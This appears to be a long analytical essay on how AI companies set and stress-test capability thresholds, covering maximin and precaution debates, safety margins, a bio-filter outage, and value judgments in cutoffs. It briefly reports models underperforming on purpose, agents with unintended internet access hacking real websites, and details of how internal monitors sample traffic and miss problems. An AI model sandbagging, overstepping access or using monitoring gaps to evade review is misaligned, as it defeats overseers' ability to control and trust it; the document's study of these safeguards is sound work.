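Anthropic's other standard, a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained, works as a limit because no benefit, however large, makes up for the lack of such an argument. But Anthropic promises to delay its own work to meet this standard only in certain competitive situations. In others, the decision seems to depend on weighing risks against benefits.

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This resembles the minimum requirement in info-gap, except that OpenAI gives no number for "sufficiently" and does not ask how wrong its estimates could be before the safeguards become insufficient. The factors listed for its Safety Advisory Group to consider are the model's abilities, the threats, the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models. They do not include the benefits of release. The group does consider disruption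 when choosing among measures that are protective enough, and tries to recommend the least disruptive.

OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards is more like maximin, since it doesn't depend on the benefits or the likelihood of harm. But OpenAI halts only after a finding about the model's abilities, whereas a company using maximin would act on any catastrophe it considered possible. For models that might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI suggests using a conservative upper bound on their ability. That resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which ranks options by their least favourable credible estimates.

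Both companies have also strengthened safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous ability, and then released the models. The precaution resembles worst-case reasoning, but a company applying maximin to the first table would have withheld the models unless the safeguards removed more than 99% of the catastrophic loss. A company maximizing expected value, at a 5% chance of catastrophe, would have needed the safeguards to remove only about 81%. So the companies either had great confidence in their safeguards or gave some weight to the benefits of release, and the wording of the frameworks allows both explanations.

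*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for attending to the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, where a person who cannot give precise probabilities decides as if the unfavourable ones were true. (Economists use "ambiguity" for missing probabilities, unlike Stirling, who uses it for disagreement about outcomes.) The other is risk avoidance, where a person gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. The difference matters when new evidence arrives. Anthropic was willing to drop the stronger protections on Claude Opus 4 if further tests were reassuring, which fits ambiguity aversion. A company motivated by risk avoidance might keep them even after learning that the chance of harm was low.

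### The dispute over precaution

Many laws and treaties contain some version of the precautionary principle, which calls for action against a threat before the evidence is complete. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts weak versions, under which a lack of full certainty is no excuse for doing nothing, but objects to the strong version. The strong version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

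Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. Slow approval of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but keeps good ones from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. In 2001 the US government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water that would cost over $200 million a year. The limit might have saved more than 100 lives a year or as few as six. Some economists estimate that every $7 million spent on regulation leads to one death, because the expense makes people poorer and poorer people are less healthy. By that estimate, the limit could have caused almost 30 deaths a year.

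The strong principle also forbids all three options in the invented release decision, because each causes harm in at least one state.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replies that the principle is reasonable if people apply it only where maximin makes sense. Gardiner (2004) takes the conditions for using maximin from John Rawls, who used it in his theory of justice. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and face outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner (2006) adds that the threat must be realistic.

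His example is a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. In one you either receive $100 or are shot, and in the other you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Most people would happily give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of being shot. This version of the principle does not lead to paralysis, because it compares the worst cases of all the options, including inaction, and one of them is usually less bad.

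Gardiner argues that climate change meets the conditions. The chance of abrupt change is unknown, some possible outcomes are catastrophic, and stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2% of world production. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that any single rule captures what people mean by precaution, and points to various navigation practices that fit people's intuitions better.

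Sunstein replies that Gardiner's argument risks being trivial, because nobody needs a principle to justify removing a possible catastrophe when doing so sacrifices almost nothing. He adds that real precautions usually require large sacrifices. In *‘We simply do not know’*, he writes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though attractive under certain conditions.

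Sunstein also defends maximin against a common criticism, which economists made of Rawls, that only someone infinitely averse to risk would judge options by their worst case. He answers that this assumes people have probabilities to work with, and maximin is meant for situations where they do not.

By 2024 the two men's views were closer than their dispute suggests. Sunstein concluded that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if it would be imprudent to wait and learn more, and he gave AI as an example. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and uses Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. The remaining dispute is over how much people may have to give up before maximin stops being reasonable.

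### Whether a model release meets Rawls's conditions

Companies rarely have reliable probabilities for the severe harms in their frameworks, but they may not need exact ones. Sunstein points out that people often know a range, and that sometimes every value in it supports the same decision. If everyone agreed that *p* was between 0.2% and 2%, expected value would favour safeguards throughout the first table, and the company could ignore maximin. If the range were 1% to 10%, the lack of reliable probabilities would matter, because the range includes the 3.1% cutoff at which the decision changes.

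Caring little for the gains is the hardest condition to meet. A company that has spent billions on a model cares a great deal about releasing it, and so might a patient waiting for a drug the model could help discover. Suppose the benefits in the harmless state were ten times as large, 100 for releasing now and 70 for releasing with safeguards. Under expected value, the cutoff for holding would rise from about 3.1% to about 18%. A company using maximin would still hold, because it ignores those benefits.

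How much the lost benefits matter depends on the length of the delay. OpenAI resolved its doubts about Astra's cyber abilities in less than four weeks. Most people could reasonably regard the benefits lost in a month as small beside a possible catastrophe. Over ten years the losses would be much larger, and far fewer people would be indifferent to them.

The severe harms in the frameworks are clearly unacceptable, but they support holding back a model only if holding it back avoids them. If a rival's model would kill as many people while the company waited, both options would have an unacceptable worst case. Under maximin, the choice would then depend on which worst case was slightly less bad, and that small difference is not a good enough reason to give up large benefits.

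Hopster notes that scholars on all sides of the debate agree that the threat must be realistic. OpenAI sets a similar requirement for the abilities it tracks most closely: it must be able to identify a causal pathway to severe harm. Capability tests help show whether a particular model could follow that pathway. When a company's tests can no longer rule out the ability in any new model, every new model meets this condition of Gardiner's test, and the company has to use the other conditions to decide which models to hold.

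Requiring people to describe the threat also excludes harms nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) suggests adding a residual state for surprises, with a weight for how seriously to take it. Under the paper's version of minimax regret, the safe option is preferred if the risky option's weighted regret in the residual state exceeds the safe option's largest regret in the listed states. Suppose the company is choosing between a safeguarded release and holding, and lists only the harmless and moderately dangerous states. The largest regret from holding is then 10 points. If a surprise could make release 290 points worse than holding, any weight above about 3.4% would favour holding. Nobody can measure that weight, but leaving out the residual state in effect sets the weight to zero.

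Gardiner's conditions for using maximin therefore fit a short delay in release much better than a long one. They are easiest to meet when a company cannot rule out that its model has dangerous abilities, expects to learn more from a few weeks of testing, and has no reason to think a rival will do the same damage in the meantime. As the delay grows or rivals catch up, the case for maximin weakens, and the company has to estimate how much good the model would do and how likely it is to cause a disaster.

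## Stress-testing a threshold policy over many futures

A table of options and outcomes can guide a decision about one model, but a company writes its threshold policy for models that don't exist yet. It must choose how often to test and how much margin to leave without knowing how fast its models will improve or how much its tests will miss. People who plan reservoirs and flood defences have a similar problem, because they build for a climate nobody can forecast well. Some of them now look for the conditions under which a plan would fail, rather than for the best forecast.

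### Searching for the futures that break a plan

The simplest way to stress-test a threshold policy is scenario analysis. Planners write a few contrasting stories about the future and ask how their policy would do in each. An AI developer might imagine that progress stalls, that a rival publishes the weights of a dangerous model, or that thieves steal its own. Such stories make people consider futures they would rather ignore. But a few stories cover few combinations of events, and planners may leave out the one that would break the policy.

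Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out in 2003, starts with a plan and uses a computer to search for futures in which it fails. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps. Participants first agree on their goals, the candidate policies, the unknowns and a model that connects them. Analysts then run each policy through many combinations of the unknowns, which Lempert says can take thousands to millions of runs. Next they search the results for clusters of failures, a step called scenario discovery. Finally they compare the trade-offs of removing each weakness, and either settle on a policy or design a better one and repeat the cycle.

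One of the largest applications concerned the Colorado River, which supplies seven US states and part of Mexico. In 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states published a study of water supply and demand up to 2060. *Adapting to a Changing Colorado River* (Groves, Fischbach and colleagues, 2013) describes the analysis. The analysts combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow, drawn from historical records, tree rings and climate models, with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs, which made 23,508 futures.

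Under existing management, Lake Mead tended to fall below its critical level when the river averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and also had an eight-year dry spell averaging less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,200 cubic metres.) The upstream states failed to deliver enough water to the downstream ones mainly in harsher futures, with an average below 13.8 million and a dry spell averaging below 11.2 million. The analysts then tried packages of measures such as conservation, reuse and desalination, which made failures rarer but did not eliminate them. States that disagreed about the climate could still accept these findings, because nobody had to say how likely a dry future was.

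Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method from Haasnoot and colleagues (2013), adds a timetable that depends on events. Each measure works only up to some point. Local pumps, for example, may keep a town dry until the water rises by a certain amount, after which the town needs regional pumps or has to move buildings. Planners map the possible sequences of measures, choose a first step that keeps later options open, and decide which warning signs should trigger a switch. They have to switch well before a measure fails, since its replacement may take years to build. The UK Environment Agency plans London's flood defences this way. In 2023 it brought the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier forward by 15 years, to 2050.

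There is some experimental evidence that such methods change decisions. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using either scenarios or forecasts. Those with scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones. This supports the method, but the experiment measured people's choices rather than the outcomes, and Lempert had helped to invent robust decision making.

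Evidence from real plans is harder to interpret. The US government declared the first official shortage on the lower Colorado in 2021, so the study had found a real weakness. But nobody knows what the states would have decided without the study.

### Nine futures for a safety margin

An invented example shows how a company could test its own policy. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a capability of 100, and the company promises to act when a test score reaches some lower alert level. The safety margin is the danger level divided by the alert level, so an alert level of 25 gives a margin of 4. The company runs the capability test every four months.

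The organization setting the threshold doesn't know how fast capability will grow or how accurate its tests are. It considers doubling times of eight, four and two months, and tests that understate capability by a factor of 1 (no error), 1.5 or 2. Pairing each doubling time with each factor gives nine futures.

The worst timing is a score just under the alert level on the day of a test. If the tests understate by 1.5, a score just under 25 conceals a true capability of about 37. If capability also doubles every two months, it reaches about 150 by the next test, and the model has crossed the danger level without setting off the alert. To prevent this, the company needs

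*margin ≥ understatement × 2<sup>months between tests ÷ doubling time</sup>*

The table gives the smallest sufficient margin in each future. A crossing counts as detected if the model reaches the danger level on the day of the next test.

| Capability doubles every | Tests are accurate | Tests understate by 1.5 | Tests understate by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 4 months | 2 | 3 | 4 |
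| 2 months | 4 | 6 | 8 |

A margin of 2 prevents an undetected crossing in two of the nine futures, a margin of 4 in seven, and a margin of 8 in all nine.

The larger margin triggers restrictions too early if progress turns out to be slow. With a margin of 8, accurate tests and an eight-month doubling time, a model reaches the alert level two years before it becomes dangerous. For much of that time, the company would block legitimate users or hold back a model for no benefit.

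Testing more often would allow a smaller margin. If the company tests each time capability grows by half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4, the worst of the nine futures needs a margin of 2.8, so a margin of 3 is enough in all of them. In the slow future with accurate tests, the alert would come about 13 months early instead of 24. But if capability doubled every two months, the company would have to test every month, which is much too often for a laboratory trial with volunteers.

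The company also needs time to act on a result. If it needs a month to interpret the test and switch on safeguards, a margin of 3 with tests at every half-doubling works in only six of the nine futures, and covering all nine takes a margin of 4. If the company hasn't built the safeguards yet, it needs a still larger margin. OpenAI's pause in August 2026, while it put new security requirements in place, shows that this work can take weeks even at a company that has prepared.

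A margin of 4 with four-month tests works in seven of nine futures, but this does not mean it has a 78% chance of working, because the share depends on which futures are included. If someone added a row for a 16-month doubling time, a margin of 2 would work in four of twelve futures instead of two of nine, though neither the policy nor the world would have changed. It is more useful to know where a policy fails. A margin of 4 with four-month tests fails only when capability doubles every two months and the tests also understate it.

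The company could therefore start with that policy and watch for both problems. If the doubling time fell below four months, a margin of 4 would no longer cover tests that understate by 2, and the company could switch to testing at every half-doubling. To learn whether its tests understate capability, it could pay outsiders to try to get better performance from the same model. If growth sped up just after a test, however, the company might notice too late. It would need a quicker measure between full tests, such as a short set of automated tasks run every week.

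All of this assumes that capability has a ratio scale, meaning that it makes sense to call one model twice as capable as another. Task length, measured by the time a skilled person would need, has such a scale, but the percentage of questions a model answers correctly does not. A model that scores 60% on a virology test need not be twice as useful to an attacker as one that scores 30%.

On an index where only differences have meaning, the company would add instead of multiplying, and the margin in points would have to cover the understatement plus the expected gain between tests. Anthropic's models have recently gained 29 points a year on the capabilities index METR used, and at that pace four months of growth would take up nearly 10 points. Neither calculation allows for a sudden jump. If a new training method quadrupled a model's capability the day after a test, even a fourfold margin would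 leave no room for an understated score.

### Triggers, test intervals and roadmaps

The companies' frameworks already contain part of an adaptive plan, because they name a condition and a response. Anthropic presented its May 2025 policy as a promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Mengesha credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers and named decision-makers, but objects that the triggers are specific to each company and each kind of hazard. The companies do not publish a table like the one above, so a reader cannot tell how fast progress would have to be for a policy to fail.

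In October 2024, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. Its evaluations had been three days late under the three-month interval. In the invented example, the same change would reduce the number of futures that a margin of 4 covers from seven to four.

Better elicitation could make up for the longer interval between tests, if it reduces the tests' understatement of capability by a larger factor than capability grows in the extra three months. That growth is a factor of 1.3 if capability doubles every eight months, 1.7 if every four and 2.8 if every two. If the extra time turned tests that understated capability by a factor of 2 into accurate ones, the change would help in the two slower cases and hurt in the fastest, so Anthropic's reason for it was sound as long as progress stayed moderate.

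Anthropic's original policy also had a sixfold buffer, measured in a model's effective computing power rather than in capability. The company reported that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not predict buffers confidently with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions, and thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved smoothly. A sixfold margin in capability would cover all nine futures with tests every three months, but only the six slowest with tests every six months.

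Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also separately analyses any model it releases that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already assessed. For a model in internal use, it does so within 30 days of finding that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. This resembles testing at every half-doubling, because growth in capability or risk can prompt an assessment before the next report is due. But Anthropic does not say how much growth counts as significant. The reports can also be up to 30 days out of date on publication, which is long enough for half a doubling in the fastest futures.

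Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and promises to grade its progress publicly. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two, by launching ambitious security research projects and by completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The company calls the goals ambitious but does not treat them as firm commitments. A pathways map would also show what Anthropic will do if a capability arrives before the security work is ready. The closest thing in its policy is an appendix that lists its commitments under different scenarios about competitors. But Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies, so the scenarios make poor warning signs.

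A stress test should also include futures in which the company does not follow its own policy. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or sidestep a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, but also to act on an obviously risky model that has not technically crossed it. In the invented example, a company that spent four months arguing over whether a crossing counted would need twice the margin if capability doubled every four months, and four times if it doubled every two months.

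### A registry of planned responses

If a model's weights leaked, its developer could not respond alone. Cloud companies might have to refuse to run the model, and hospitals or power companies might have to guard against its attacks. Mengesha argues that at present these organisations would discuss their responses for the first time during the crisis, or act without knowing one another's plans.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan in a standard format, stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and overlaps, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. It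 could make the scenarios public but might share the detailed responses only with the organisations involved.

For example, a developer might promise to notify cloud companies within six hours of losing its model's weights, and a cloud company might promise to block the stolen model as soon as it could recognise it. These plans fail together if the developer has never prepared a way for others to recognise its model, even though each plan looks sensible on its own. Someone who read the two filings side by side could discover this before a theft.

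Organisations have reasons not to take part. Each pays for its own preparation while everyone benefits, and a company that keeps its intentions vague has more freedom later. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if their stated trigger occurred and they did nothing. This would work for a trigger that outsiders can see, such as weights appearing online, but would be hard to enforce for a "significant" rise in capability, which only the company can measure and can interpret in its own favour.

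Other fields have comparable arrangements. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for classifying accidents so they don't have to agree on terms during an emergency. Mengesha also cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know how much was enough.

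The experiments only partly support the registry. If the players failed because they distrusted one another, sharing plans would help. But a registry would not reveal where the dangerous capability level is, and the players lacked that kind of information.

Mengesha also acknowledges that companies might file plans they cannot carry out, that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios, and that everyone might feel safer than they should. A small voluntary version would need only scenarios, participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans. That seems worth trying, because even one exercise could reveal a mismatch like the one in the example, and it would cost little compared with training a model.

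### Eleven months without filters

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. No choice of margin would have prevented this failure. The threshold had worked as intended in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the classifiers.

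The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of traffic for review, so no alarm could reveal the problem.

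Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and 757 of them came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from authorised attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the authorised attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

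That conclusion is plausible, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised the dangerous transcripts among 133 million exchanges. Anthropic also concluded that the discovery makes it more likely that there are other "similar issues unknown to us". It changed its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low, because its report at the time had not considered the contractor platforms.

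The nine futures in the invented example differ in the speed of progress and the accuracy of the tests. In all of them, safeguards work once the company switches them on. With a margin of 8, Anthropic would have installed its filters earlier, but the same flag would still have turned them off for contractors.

Analysts could have included a more general future in which some traffic bypasses the filters for unknown reasons. Suppose the filters stop 99% of the dangerous requests they see, but 5% of dangerous requests bypass them. Then about 6% get through instead of 1%. Improving the filters to stop 99.9% would reduce this only to about 5.1%, so the company would do better to look for unfiltered routes. This test is useful even if nobody knows what would cause the gap, but someone still has to think of the possibility and guess how large the gap might be.

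Anthropic's argument about misalignment also depends on its list of threats being sufficient, and Mowshowitz denies that it is. The company lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. Mowshowitz replies that success against these eight dangers is good evidence about an unlisted one only if the company did not design its defences with the eight in mind. The objection seems right, and it applies to any stress test written by the same people as the policy. An outside group could reduce the problem by choosing some of the futures and keeping them secret until the policy is final.

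### Protection against failures nobody listed

Monitoring can catch a harm that nobody predicted, provided it covers the place where the harm occurs. Mowshowitz mentions an evaluation at Anthropic in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its monitoring to most other internal work by its advanced AI agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

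Examining everything closely would cost too much. Anthropic heavily monitors the riskiest uses in its internal traffic and samples others at rates as low as 0.02%. If 1,000 dangerous exchanges were hidden in traffic sampled at that rate, the sample would have about an 18% chance of including at least one. Sampling at 0.2% would raise the chance to about 86%, at ten times the cost.

Anthropic's staff read about 50 suspicious records a week, after a second automated stage has cut false alarms about 185-fold. In two tests, that stage also discarded most of the real problems. Mowshowitz recommends giving every output some chance of inspection and flagging anything the monitor cannot explain, so that neither people nor models can learn which areas escape scrutiny.

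Keeping raw records helps with failures that monitors miss. Anthropic could investigate its contractor traffic only because the transcripts still existed. But keeping every conversation for a year puts privacy at risk, because many conversations are personal and thieves could steal them.

Reversibility limits how long a failure lasts once someone has found it. In April 2026, an outsider warned Anthropic that contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks Mythos Preview had been accessible without biology filters. Anthropic could end the access but could not take back any answers the contractors had already received.

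To be able to withdraw a model, a company must keep it on its own servers, so users lose the privacy and independence of running it themselves. Reversing a training mistake can also be expensive. Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic found that a faulty dataset had been teaching the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to misbehave. Fixing the dataset largely corrected the behaviour, but the company still went back to a point before the mistake and repeated the training from there.

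Redundancy means having another safeguard when one fails. In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers: control over who has access, filters during a conversation, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new ways around the filters. On the contractor platforms, a single flag disabled both the filters and the records that later layers needed, which left little except the vendors' weak background checks. Safeguards that depend on the same setting can fail together, so a company gains more from one separate layer than from several of these.

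Each layer takes computing power and blocks some legitimate users. Extra layers also make a system harder to understand, which is why the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that safety devices can themselves cause accidents. A precaution with fewer of these drawbacks is to check constantly that the existing layers work. A company could test every platform daily with a harmless request that its filters should block, and raise an alarm if the request got an answer. Such a test would probably have exposed the gap on the contractor platforms within a day.

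## Finding the value judgments in a technical cutoff

A capability threshold involves value judgments even though it can look purely technical, much like the weight limit on a bridge. The engineers who set a weight limit also decide what chance of collapse is acceptable, and the number on the sign doesn't show that decision. AI companies make similar decisions about how much danger to accept, and for whose benefit. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can leave such decisions to someone else.

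### Can experts report only the evidence?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

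AI companies fit this description closely, because the people who assess a model also have a say in its release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends whether to deploy it, though the company's leaders make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide both whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to proceed with deployment, so when they accept that a model is below a threshold, they know what the company will do next.

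The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Jeffrey pointed out that people use the same hypothesis for many purposes, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others. A 5% chance that a model could help a novice make a pathogen might be tolerable if only forty vetted vaccine researchers will use it and intolerable if a billion people will, so no single standard of acceptance suits both cases.

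Following this advice would improve the companies' reports, because readers could see how likely the experts thought the danger was. But the frameworks attach duties to findings such as "High" or "Critical", so somebody still has to turn a 5% probability into a yes or a no. If the same two officers choose the probability and make the decision, they can adjust the probability to suit the decision.

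Rudner had expected a reply like Jeffrey's and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Many philosophers found this unconvincing, because a person can be 5% confident of something without accepting any further hypothesis. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics of Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise on policy, because they have to put their beliefs into a form that others can use. Suppose an adviser's opinion falls between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and the report allows only those two ratings. Rounding down increases the chance that readers will ignore a real danger, and rounding up increases the chance of a needless delay. Anthropic's risk reports use ratings of this kind.

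In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices that scientists make before they have a result. In one of her examples, pathologists studying dioxin, a toxic pollutant, counted different numbers of tumours in the same slides of rat livers. Calling the borderline slides cancerous raises the risk of a false alarm, and calling them benign raises the risk of missing a real hazard. Any probability calculated from the counts depends on that choice, which is a problem for Jeffrey's division of labour. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that scientists cannot keep values out of the weighing of evidence.

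AI testers make the same kind of choice when they decide how long to let a model keep trying or how to score refusals. The scoring of refusals was enough to move Astra across OpenAI's tacit-knowledge cutoff.

In Douglas's view, values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they are never evidence themselves. An assessor may therefore ask for another month of tests because a mistake could kill thousands of people, but may not conclude that a model is safe because its launch is near. This is a good rule for a company's experts, though outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the experts had followed it.

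In 2013, Gregor Betz defended value-free science by recommending that scientists hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. They can give a range, state their assumptions, or report only what they cannot exclude. OpenAI did something like this when it published both of Astra's scores. It could also hedge its report of Astra's seven failures in Irregular's hardest category, by saying that Astra's success rate on similar targets is below 35% with 95% confidence, or below 48% with 99% confidence. People with very different values could accept both statements.

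Betz's proposal therefore works well for published test results but less well as advice on release, because a sufficiently hedged report can support any decision. For example, "we cannot rule it out" may soon be true of every new model. Hedging moves the value judgment from the test report to the release decision, where outsiders can examine it only if the company writes it down.

### A cutoff from the cost of two mistakes

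The value judgment can be written as a short formula. Suppose a company must treat a model either as dangerous or as safe, and let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous. A false alarm costs *C*, and a miss, which means treating a dangerous model as safe, costs *M*. Both are costs over and above those of the right decision. The expected cost of treating the model as dangerous is (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected cost of treating it as safe is *pM*. The company should treat it as dangerous when

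*pM > (1 − p)C, which means p > C ÷ (C + M)*

If *C* is 10 and *M* is 1,000, the cutoff is 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. If *M* is only 100, the cutoff is 10 ÷ 110, or about 9%. Two executives who agree that the probability is 5% but use these different values of *M* would make opposite decisions, and further testing of the model would not settle their disagreement.

The formula also shows how much evidence a company needs for a rule-out. Take the invented case in which a new model has a 30% chance of having a dangerous ability, and the company's tests wrongly clear 5% of models that have it and rightly clear 80% of models that don't. If the tests clear the new model, the chance that it still has the ability is

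*(0.3 × 0.05) ÷ (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 2.6%*

That is good enough if the cutoff is 9%, but not if it is 1%. To get below 1%, the company would need tests that wrongly clear fewer than about 1.9% of dangerous models. This illustrates Rudner's argument that tests have to be better when a miss would be worse.

The cutoff also depends on what the company does when it treats a model as dangerous. In the earlier invented release decision, the cutoff was about 0.1% for adding safeguards but about 3.1% for holding the model, because if the model is harmless, the company loses much less by adding safeguards than by holding it. A company should therefore add safeguards on weaker evidence than it needs to hold a model.

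Disputes about *M* are partly factual, because *M* depends on how likely a miss is to end in disaster. Suppose a false alarm would cost $1 billion and a disaster $200 billion. If a miss has a 5% chance of leading to the disaster, *M* is $10 billion and the cutoff is about 9%. If the chance is 50%, *M* is $100 billion and the cutoff is about 1%. But researchers cannot discover how many dollars a life is worth, or whether a company's lost profit should count in the same way as a stranger's death.

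One can also infer from a company's behaviour how it weighs misses against false alarms. A company that takes precautions whenever *p* is above 10% acts as if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it takes precautions whenever *p* is above 1%, it acts as if a miss were 99 times as bad. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the probability at which it acts, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for either.

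The formula assumes that the company wants to minimise expected cost. A company using maximin would treat a model as dangerous at any probability above zero. The formula also requires a value for *p*. The experts may disagree about that value, but this matters only if the cutoff falls inside the range of their estimates.

### Auditing two thresholds

The formula covers only some of the judgments behind a threshold. A reader can look for the others by asking seven questions. The table applies these questions to the two companies' thresholds for AI models that can help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons. "Stated" means the company has published the judgment. "Implied" means a reader can infer at least part of it from the wording or the company's actions.

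| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | Stated: chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Stated: biological and chemical threats, chosen by five published criteria |
| How severe must they be? | Implied: "catastrophic", without a number | Stated: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Against what baseline? | Not visible | Stated: the tools available in 2021 |
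| Who bears the risk, and who gains? | Implied: costs and benefits to the whole world | Not visible |
| Which error is worse? | Implied: a miss | Implied: a miss |
| How large is the margin? | Not visible | Implied: published score cutoffs, but not how far they are from danger |
| What does the company withhold? | Stated: it discloses each redaction in its risk reports | Implied: it may redact or summarise results |

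OpenAI is more explicit about which harms count. Its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already possible without advanced AI), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Each criterion excludes some risks. Requiring harm to be instantaneous or irremediable excludes slow damage that society could repair, and requiring it to be measurable excludes dangers for which nobody has a good test. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable risks.

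When OpenAI adopted these criteria, it also moved persuasion out of the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information. These explanations are reasonable, and a threshold without a test would be hard to use, but being hard to measure does not make a danger smaller.

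On severity, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. A reader has to guess whether an attack that killed 500 people would qualify. Under OpenAI's definition, such an attack would count as severe harm only if it also left thousands gravely injured or did enormous economic damage. OpenAI acknowledges that it chose a high bar and says its other safety measures cover many lesser harms.

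Both companies also use a second baseline, the risk that other companies' models already create. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to this baseline. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI measures a model's abilities against the tools of 2021, but the safeguards it requires can depend on what its competitors are doing now.

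Anthropic's rules for marginal risk mainly cover disclosure and approval. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies. If an argument about marginal risk is a major part of a decision to proceed, the risk report needs approval from the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as from the two officers. These rules matter because small additions accumulate. If ten companies each release a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%, although each company can truthfully say that it added only about one percentage point.

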